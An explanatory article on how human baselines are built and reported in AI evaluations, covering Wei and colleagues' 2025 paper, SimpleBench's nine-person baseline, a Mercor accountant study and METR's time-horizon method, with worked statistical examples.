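# "Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency": the 2025 paper and what it means for comparing AI with people

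## What the paper argues and what it asks researchers to do

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a test, used as a reference point for an AI system's score. For example, to find out whether a system answers biology questions better than a biologist, researchers give the same questions to biologists and compare the results. People who take the test for this purpose are called baseliners. Such comparisons have become common for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Based on these comparisons, developers often describe the models as "super-human".

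In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that the human data used to compare AI with people is usually too weak to support claims about how the two compare. Researchers collect the data with too little care and document it too thinly for anyone else to judge it. Existing methods therefore cannot reliably establish how large the difference between models and people is, or sometimes whether there is one. Wei and colleagues do not claim that models fall short of people.

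### Why a score needs a reference point

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. That result is impressive, and perhaps alarming, if specialists average 40% on the same questions, but poor if school pupils average 95%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use the same figure in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests on chemical and biological misuse, to show that readers can't judge the real-world risk from a score of 60% alone. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that nine countries and the European Union support, recommends using human baselines to decide whether a score of 10% is strong or weak. It also recommends that the baselines be statistically robust.

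Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), citing Wei and colleagues, observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. If the baseline is set too low, researchers can therefore move on from a problem too early. Kulveit and colleagues' own objection to the convention is that pitting AI against people steers developers towards replacing workers, and they would rather test people and AI in teams. But they also want to keep standalone tests, and their proposal still requires good human data, because researchers can't tell whether a team achieves more than either member could alone without measuring the person alone.

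Construct validity and elicitation are measurement terms that recur in this debate. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A multiple-choice paper on laboratory technique has low construct validity as a test of laboratory skill if candidates can pass by ruling out implausible options. The problem is widespread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* describes a review of 445 benchmarks, many of which rest on unclear definitions or weak analysis. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model or a person through time, tools, instructions or incentives. Examples include letting a model search the web and paying a chemist a bonus for a high score.

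A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, and it shows how uncertain an estimate is. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, experts average 62% on a test, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 68% would beat that average but still fall inside the interval, so experts as a group might actually be better than the model. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. A study with 80% power for a ten-point gap would detect a real gap of that size in about four out of five repetitions.

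### Earlier criticism

Cowley, Natter and colleagues had raised such objections before Wei and colleagues did. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), they examined several well-known claims of superhuman performance and found basic facts missing: how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, how much they differed from one another, and exactly what they saw. One claim about image classification was based on a single human annotator. Cowley and colleagues proposed three principles: researchers should design the human test around the differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials that people and algorithms face, and follow the ordinary practices of psychology, such as running pilot studies, getting ethical review and reporting variability.

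They then ran an experiment to demonstrate the principles. The task was one-shot learning, which means recognising a new category from a single example. Participants saw five classes of object with five examples each, then one example of a new class, and then had to sort further objects into the right class. The objects were meaningless computer-generated shapes, because people already have years of experience with things like dogs and chairs. The researchers also showed blurred reminder images during the test to avoid penalising people for a limited working memory that the algorithm does not share. They kept 134 participants after quality checks and gathered 50 responses for each trial.

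| Examples seen of the class | Algorithm, easy trials | People, easy trials | Algorithm, hard trials | People, hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 92.7% | 94.6% | 79.6% | 71.9% |
| One | 54.4% | 95.8% | 36.7% | 70.4% |

On hard trials with familiar classes, the algorithm beat people by almost eight points. A team that ran only those trials could have reported correct numbers and claimed superhuman performance for a system that performed very poorly on the ability in question.

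Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined natural language understanding (NLU), where such claims had become common. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English-language tasks, the human baseline had fallen to eighth in the public ranking, and the best systems beat it on six tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues looked at how each human score was produced and found people tested on a fraction of the questions, low or undisclosed pay, inconsistent scoring and little information about who the annotators were. They also found errors in the answer keys. In one reading-comprehension item, "Mass of the object" was marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect, so a careful human reader could get it right only by luck. A trained system may still score the point by picking up regularities in how a dataset's creators label answers.

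Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the evidence showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better. The systems they discussed are long out of date, and some of the faults came from how those systems got their scores, by exploiting quirks of the data or overlap between training and test sets. But there were also faults in the answer keys and in how researchers tested people, which a stronger model would not fix. They recommended training and paying people properly, describing the annotator pool, and publishing individual answers so that others can recompute the baseline.

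### From workshop paper to checklist

These two papers lacked breadth. Cowley and colleagues offered principles and one worked experiment, and Tedeschi and colleagues dissected two benchmarks in detail. Wei and colleagues set out to review the practice systematically. They first presented the work at a workshop on trust in language models at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, under the title *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*. That version covered 113 human baselines. The full position paper (a paper that argues for a course of action) covered 115 and appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. The earlier abstract describes a framework for assessing how existing baselines were built, and the later one adds recommendations for building new ones.

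This account of the paper's method and recommendations is based on the abstract, ICML's lay summary and later works that cite the paper.

Wei and colleagues began with a meta-review of the literature on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which deals with how numbers can represent things like ability. From this they derived a framework with recommendations for designing, executing and reporting a human baseline, and condensed the recommendations into a checklist. They then applied the checklist to the 115 existing studies to see where those fell short. Researchers can also use it to plan a new baseline.

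The lay summary that accompanies *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* explains the reasoning behind the first step. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have long had to measure differences between groups of people, so their methods are an obvious place to look for ways to compare people with AI. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) drew on a similar range of fields for broader advice on testing general-purpose AI. According to the lay summary, the review found that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy", because many studies tested too few people and many others in effect gave the people and the AI different tasks. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise the findings similarly and add a third fault, the absence of any reported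 uncertainty.

Rigor and transparency belong together in the title because a reviewer working from published papers often cannot tell a careless study from a careful one that was badly described. If a paper omits how the baseliners were chosen, the researchers may have selected them sensibly or just for convenience. Better documentation would let readers identify the good baselines, though it would not improve the baselines themselves.

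### The recommendations that STREAM draws from the paper

McCaslin and colleagues, who write about chemical and biological risk, repeatedly cite Wei and colleagues when explaining what a developer should disclose about a human baseline. Little of this advice is specific to those risks.

The first consideration is sample size, which researchers should ideally set with a power calculation. Before recruiting anyone, they decide how small a difference they need to detect and work out how many people that requires. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. With too few people, the baseline is noisy, and whether a model passes or fails may depend on who happened to take the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more recent reporting scheme, also requires a power analysis or some other justification of sample size.

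Human baselines still fall short of what the paper recommends. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI systems build AI agents, has a baseline from only two people, and even that is unusual because benchmarks for agents rarely include human baselines without AI. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, the researchers recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but this guaranteed only two attempts at each task. Specialists with those credentials are scarce and expensive, and a power calculation alone seems unlikely to make them easier to recruit.

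A larger sample does not correct recruitment bias. If all the experts belong to one research group, the baseline describes that group, and recruiting more of its members only narrows the confidence interval around the same skewed figure. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to rely on whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowdworkers. Cowley and colleagues would exclude members of the research team altogether, because they already have ideas about how the task should be done. The right population depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is a reasonable basis for claims about "human-level" ability in general, but it is no use for deciding whether a model matches a virologist.

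This is why researchers are asked to define "expert" clearly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' complaint that developers describe a model as "above human average" without specifying how skilled the humans were. One study may count a doctorate in a neighbouring field as expertise while another does not, so without a definition readers cannot tell whom the model has outperformed. Even well-defined experts are expert in only some of the questions. In STREAM's invented example, experts average 62% overall, but the microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery mechanisms. A model that scored 65% on both sets would do worse than these microbiologists on the first and better on the second.

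The form of the test can also distort a human baseline. Most benchmarks are built for models, which can take in a long block of text and return an answer in a rigid format. People given the same material may lose marks because they are confused or tired. The baseline then partly measures their patience with the interface, which is a failure of construct validity. McCaslin and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, advise using an interface suited to people, such as an ordinary survey form. This is in tension with the advice in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* to give people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. The one-shot experiment suggests a way to reconcile the two. Cowley and colleagues added blurred reminder images for people so that the ability under test would stay the same. Such a change is defensible as long as the researchers disclose it.

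Because human time costs money, researchers often give people only part of a benchmark, then compare their score with the model's score on all of it. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from 100 questions per task. On one of them, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, that was about 3% of the test. People will look better than they are if the selected questions are easier than the rest, and worse if they are harder. A simple partial remedy is to report the model's score on the questions people answered.

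Human and model scores also need to be calculated in the same way. Tedeschi and colleagues found that some SuperGLUE baselines were averages of individual scores, while others came from a majority vote among several annotators. Suppose five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, so a model that scores 88% would beat the first baseline and fall short of the second. Real annotators tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually raises the score by less than this. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline, a demanding standard that would be unfair to a model judged only on its average run. The human and model scores also need a measure of uncertainty, so that readers can distinguish a real gap from chance.

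The last group of recommendations concerns using time, tools and incentives to get the best performance from people. Developers put great effort into doing this for models, but a baseliner who is rushed, badly paid or denied a calculator will score below their ability, making the model look stronger than it is. Crowdworkers earned about $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE reading task, and Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the large gap between people and machines, though they did not test it. In a safety report, the same error makes a model seem more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose the time limit, the resources and, for full marks, the incentives. They follow Wei and colleagues in suggesting time limits like those a real malicious actor would face. The specialists who sat TasteVal had unusually generous conditions,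 as the researchers paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting.

Tools have become the awkward item on this list because the obvious tool for many jobs is now an AI system. TasteVal's baseliners had an AI model to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The two people who attempted the *AppSci-Bench* tasks could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent they were compared with. Neither the people nor the agent scored consistently higher, and their scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks. That correlation may come partly from some tasks being hard for anyone and partly from Opus 4.8 being on both sides of the comparison.

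## Two comparisons with few participants: SimpleBench and an accounting study

A small sample matters more when the scores are close. SimpleBench's nine participants were enough to show that people handled everyday trick questions better than the models of 2024, but they are far too few to show whether people or models are ahead now. In the accounting study, a sample of twelve accountants was large enough to show that Claude Opus 5 outscored them, but what the test measured is less clear.

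### SimpleBench and its nine participants

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and deceptive wording, each with six options. Its creators wanted the questions to be easy for people with a high-school education but not for models. On an early version of the Simple Bench site, they wrote that English speakers "can score 90%+". They later published a human baseline of 83.7%, the average score of nine people. According to *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by the software company Tabbit, the nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 random questions. Models answer all 213 questions five times, and their score is the average of the five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Epoch AI calls the human figure provisional.

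Nine people each answered 25 questions, giving 225 answers, or about one per question. That is too few to show whether a particular question is hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked.

For a time, the SimpleBench team compared the human average of 83.7% with 81.9% for Claude Fable 5, then the top model, and wrote that people outperformed every model tested. That average came from only nine people, so it is uncertain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption for illustration, not a published figure), a typical person scores about 10 points away from the average. The uncertainty in the average of nine people is then 10 divided by the square root of 9, or 3.3 points. For a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 times that far in each direction, from about 76% to 91%, and the model's 81.9% is well inside that range.

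A smaller standard deviation would still not support the claim. Even if all nine people were equally able, their scores would differ by chance because each answered only 25 questions. With an average of 83.7%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, which gives an interval from 78% to 89%. The interval would exclude 81.9% only if the standard deviation were below about 2.3 points.

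A power calculation gives the number of people needed for a firmer answer. If the model's score is treated as exact, 80% power with the usual 5% false-alarm rate requires about 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² people. With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a gap of 5 points requires 7.85 × (10 ÷ 5)², or about 32 people. A study with nine people would detect a gap of that size only about a quarter of the time.

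Models have since passed the human average. In Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. By late November the SimpleBench team had crossed out the sentence about Claude Fable and the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's subtitle, and had moved the leaderboard to another site. The table applies the same formula to models from different dates. Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from the SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's comes from Doroshenko, whose newsletter recorded Claude Fable 5 overtaking that model in June 2026.

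| Model | Score | Difference from the human average | People needed to detect a gap this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | −7.3 points | about 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | −4.1 points | about 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | −1.8 points | about 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | −0.1 points | about 78,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | +2.9 points | about 93 |

The model that now leads also scores within the interval from 76% to 91%, so the nine-person sample cannot establish that models were ahead in September any more than it could establish that humans were ahead in June. The models have clearly improved, since their scores do not depend on the human data. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% when the team first published the nine-person figure, and nine people were enough to establish a gap of 42 points. The sample became too small as the models approached the human score,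 which is also when people began to care which was ahead.

Recruiting more people would take fewer answers in total than giving each person more questions. If everyone answered all 213 questions, most of the luck would disappear and about 15 people would be enough for a 5-point gap, but they would have to give about 3,200 answers in total, compared with 800 from 32 people answering 25 questions each.

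A newer test of easy questions raises a similar problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that they consider straightforward for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four related prompts. Kelly and colleagues treat this drop as a deficit in reliability. It may be one, but people make mistakes too. Someone who gets 97% of single prompts right, and errs at random, would get all four right about 89% of the time. Whether the models are less reliable than people therefore depends on a few percentage points in the human error rate, and a baseline of nine people could not measure a difference that small.

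### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Sample size matters much less in a study by Mercor, a company that pays professionals to help train and grade AI. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 certified public accountants, who hold the main American accounting licence, to work through four month-end closes. In a month-end close, accountants check and finalise a company's books for the month. The participants searched the company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and delivered a table of results.

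The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton puts the cost of each grading criterion met at $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants. Eighteen months earlier, the best models still scored below the accountants' average.

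Only twelve accountants took part, but the small sample hardly affects who scored higher. Even if they differed as widely as the reported range permits, with some averaging 0% and the rest 90%, the upper end of the 95% interval around their average would be about 66%. Testing more accountants would make the human score more precise but would not change the order.

The small number of scenarios is a more serious limit. The twenty perfect attempts cover only four scenarios, which Mercor had simplified from a harder benchmark called APEX-Accounting. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) introduced the full version in July in *APEX-Accounting*. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model solved more than 2.6% of the 160 tasks in all eight of its runs. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, which now covers 100 tasks, gives a top score of 71.5% and still concludes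 that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

Accountants would not necessarily do better on the full set. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would". This assumes a professional would score 100%, but Barton's accountants scored 37% on easier versions of the tasks. The perfect scores came from the more than 40 accountants, with a median of 11 years' experience, who wrote the tasks, solved them and wrote the grading rules, so they knew which mistakes to avoid.

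Those traps explain much of the 37%. Mercor originally built the tasks to defeat models, so the authors added realistic requirements that were easy to miss and built on one another. One overlooked number could therefore spoil most of the answer. In an invented example, someone who gets each of ten linked steps right 90% of the time will get the final figure right only about 35% of the time. That is a poor result for finished accounts, but it does not mean that the person is incompetent at two-thirds of accounting. The added requirements demanded close attention across many files, and newer models were better at that than the accountants, even though the tasks were designed to be hard for models.

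The setting made the work harder still. Participants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company built up over months. The model had neither, so the conditions were equal in a narrow sense, but accountants normally rely on both to do their job. One task author told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". The study also left out talking to clients and working out what to ask them. Barton acknowledges all of this and says the results do not mean accountants are replaceable.

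The headline nevertheless says that AI "Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", and the word "junior" is doubtful. The participants averaged about five and a half years of experience. Before the study, the task authors expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants' 37% was slightly better than expected if they were junior, but far worse if they were mid-level. In the second case, the task authors may have misjudged the difficulty, or the participants may not have been at their best. Wei and colleagues' request that researchers define their experts applies here even though the gap is enormous.

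Mercor also has a commercial interest in such results. It says it licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks and will run its closed accounting benchmark on any leading model on request. Evidence that models have mastered existing tasks helps to sell harder ones, and Barton argues that benchmarks should move towards work that was previously impossible or too expensive. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the many reasons for caution that Mercor published suggest it wasn't only trying to impress. But its commercial interest is a good reason for someone who doesn't sell tests to repeat the study with ordinary accounting work.

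Models look weaker on less tidy work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), from another company that sells data to AI developers, tests agents on tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, but it didn't mention that she would lose this exclusion if the sale slipped past about August 2027. Surge AI reports that the best model passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting 95% of the grading rubric. Given the results of the accounting study, a tax professional working alone under the same rules might not pass most attempts either.

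### Whether people should be tested alone

In both comparisons, people worked without AI and the AI worked without people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, a position paper at ICML 2025, argue that researchers should more often use "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Like Kulveit and colleagues, who made a similar case at ICML 2026, they worry that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people. Joint tests would reward systems that help people, and would directly measure qualities that matter only to a user, such as whether an explanation is useful. Haupt and Brynjolfsson add that joint tests can be harder and more realistic than current ones.

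The AI system that performs best alone may not be the best partner for people. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that making a model more accurate can make a team of people and AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complicated model will fail.

A field study of accountants, described by MIT Sloan, gives the objection some support. Accountants using AI software closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers. Firms choose whether to adopt such software, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of firms that adopt it. The benefits were also uneven. Stanford GSB reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's output was uncertain, while junior staff more often accepted it even when the software had flagged the uncertainty. An employer deciding how to introduce the software would need to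 know about this difference, but testing people alone and AI alone would not reveal it.

However, Mercor's study began as a test of people with AI. Barton and colleagues wanted to measure how much AI improved the accountants' work, but gave up because the models alone had already scored 100%. An accountant working with Claude Opus 5 could at best have matched the model's own score. A joint test needs tasks on which the AI alone leaves room for improvement, and researchers find those by testing the AI alone first. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and propose cheap standalone tests for screening, simulated users for developing ways to collaborate, and real participants for systems close to deployment.

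Whether researchers also need people's unaided scores depends on the decision. A firm choosing between two AI assistants doesn't need those scores, because it can give each assistant to some of its staff and compare their work. To find out whether either assistant is worth having, it needs to know how well staff do without one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore include people working alone in the study they propose as a first step, in which programmers fix real software faults. The study would also include AI working alone and two forms of collaboration, and would test people without AI before and after the assisted session to see whether they had learned anything. Even the simulated users require human data, because current simulations probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real people, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

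A firm deciding whether to hand a task over entirely to AI also needs a human score, from people working as they normally do, with colleagues, context and their usual software. If that software includes AI, the relevant comparison is between AI alone and an accountant using AI. A score from accountants who had AI taken away would reflect how they used to work.

Small samples are also a problem for joint tests, which compare people working with AI to people working without it. Both groups' scores are uncertain, so under the assumptions used for SimpleBench, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 63 people in each group, or 126 in total. That is more than ten times as many as Mercor hired. Testing the same people under both conditions would reduce the number. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people also differ in how well they work with AI, and researchers do not yet have an established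 way to measure that skill.

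## Measuring AI by how long people take: METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how long people need for a task, whereas SimpleBench and Mercor compared people's scores with models' scores. METR uses those times to work out the length of task a model can complete half the time, which is the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

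A horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long people take on the tasks, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Because horizons are measured in human time, every model's horizon would have doubled if METR's baseliners had all taken twice as long.

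### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66 tasks are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them to measure early models such as GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

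METR first times people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the task's length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. The geometric mean suits these data because people's speeds differ by multiples rather than fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

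The model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at 2-hour tasks and 20% at 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one.

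### Who supplied the human times

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. They succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts. The paper's main text gives 558 attempts, which includes RE-Bench. For 21 tasks, nobody succeeded under proper conditions, so researchers estimated the task lengths from informal trial runs and similar tasks.

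This is far more human data than nine people answering trick questions can provide, but METR had to spread it over many tasks, and a typical HCAST task has only about four times from successful attempts. METR has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that experts estimated the length of 29% of those tasks, compared with about one in eight in the original collection.

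RE-Bench instead gave its baseliners a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length of every task at eight hours. It counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised that average. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it by early 2026. On four RE-Bench tasks where its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in half its attempts or fewer, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

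The baseliners were skilled but new to the specific work. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters, using a handful of real issues from one of METR's software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that takes a capable newcomer two hours, and an employee who knows the project might finish it in a few minutes.

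### Whether human time measures difficulty

Human time is only useful as a scale if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is true overall across METR's range of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicts whether a model will succeed on tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

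Part of the reason may be how people spend those minutes. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So two tasks could take equally long even though one is much harder.

Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length.

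These differences can mislead anyone who reads the curve as a record of what happens during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve's shape can't support some analysts' conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure in every hour and the other half a 50% risk. Across all tasks, the agent fails 30% of the time in the first hour. Among the attempts still going, it fails 24% of the time in the second hour and 19% in the third. The failure rate falls because attempts at the harder tasks tend to end sooner, even though the risk within each task stays the same.

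Zhao then used repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two explanations. In the original data, the results for five leading models are evidence against a falling risk, given several assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

### Failed attempts

If a third person works for 8 hours on the task that two people finished in 1 and 4 hours, and fails, METR leaves that attempt out and the task's length stays at 2 hours. The third person evidently needed more than 8 hours, so counting the failure as 8 gives a minimum length of about 3.2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 4 × 8). Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes models look less capable.

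Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for doing it anyway. They could not afford enough attempts to work out how people's chance of success on each task grows with time. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme added to these failures, because contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. Wei and colleagues want researchers to consider and report such incentives.

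These are good reasons to ignore an attempt abandoned after 20 minutes, but weaker reasons to ignore one that lasted all day. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for durations where only a minimum is known, could include both attempts while accounting for how long each lasted. In a January 2026 account of the method's limits, written by one of the paper's main authors, METR agreed that this would increase the measured task lengths. The increase is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

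The failures also make it hard to say how the baseliners themselves would do on METR's scale. Their time horizon, calculated in the same way as a model's, was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Taken literally, this means o3 had already overtaken them. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with a model's. The choice of human baseline matters less for forecasts of when AI will catch up. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, measures models relative to people, and its author reported in a comment that a stronger human baseline moved the projected date only from early to late 2026.

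### How far single horizons can be wrong

Human times are noisy even when people succeed. In a research note from March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Under the same noise model, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

Noise also tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task that went slowly than a 40-hour task that went quickly, because METR's collection has plenty of shorter tasks and none above 30 hours. This inflates the time horizons of the best models, because those estimates depend most on the longest tasks.

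*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which could arise if METR happened to hire unusually fast or slow workers, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

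| Change to the human times | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed attempts | Horizons rise 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume all baseliners were unusually fast or slow | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |
| Use the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean | Average human times rise about 25% | METR, January 2026 |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models' horizons fall 10–15% | METR, March 2026 |
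| Correct for noise in task lengths | Best models' horizons fall about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | METR, March 2026 |

The corrections don't all point the same way, so nobody can say with confidence whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

Including uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, mainly because the intervals were already wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a handful of RE-Bench tasks that the model did well on.

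### Why the trend survives, and what could break it

An error that multiplies every human time by the same number also multiplies every horizon by that number. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, a rise from 1 hour to 2 becomes a rise from 2 hours to 4, which is still one doubling. The error only changes the date when models reach a given horizon. At the paper's central estimate of a 207-day doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by about eight months.

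Kwa and colleagues give a similar comparison for forecasts. Starting from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, the trend reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the trend would get there 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would get there 4.8 years later. METR therefore cares more about the slope of the trend than about any single model's horizon.

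Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose the short tasks have the right lengths but the longest appear twice as long as they are. METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. The true number would be about 12, so the true doubling time would be only 8% longer than the measured one. But if horizons recently appeared to rise from 1 hour to 8, the true rise would be from 1 hour to 4. That is two doublings instead of three, so the true doubling time over that period would be 50% longer. The error would hardly affect the long-run trend, but it could make progress falsely appear to have sped up recently.

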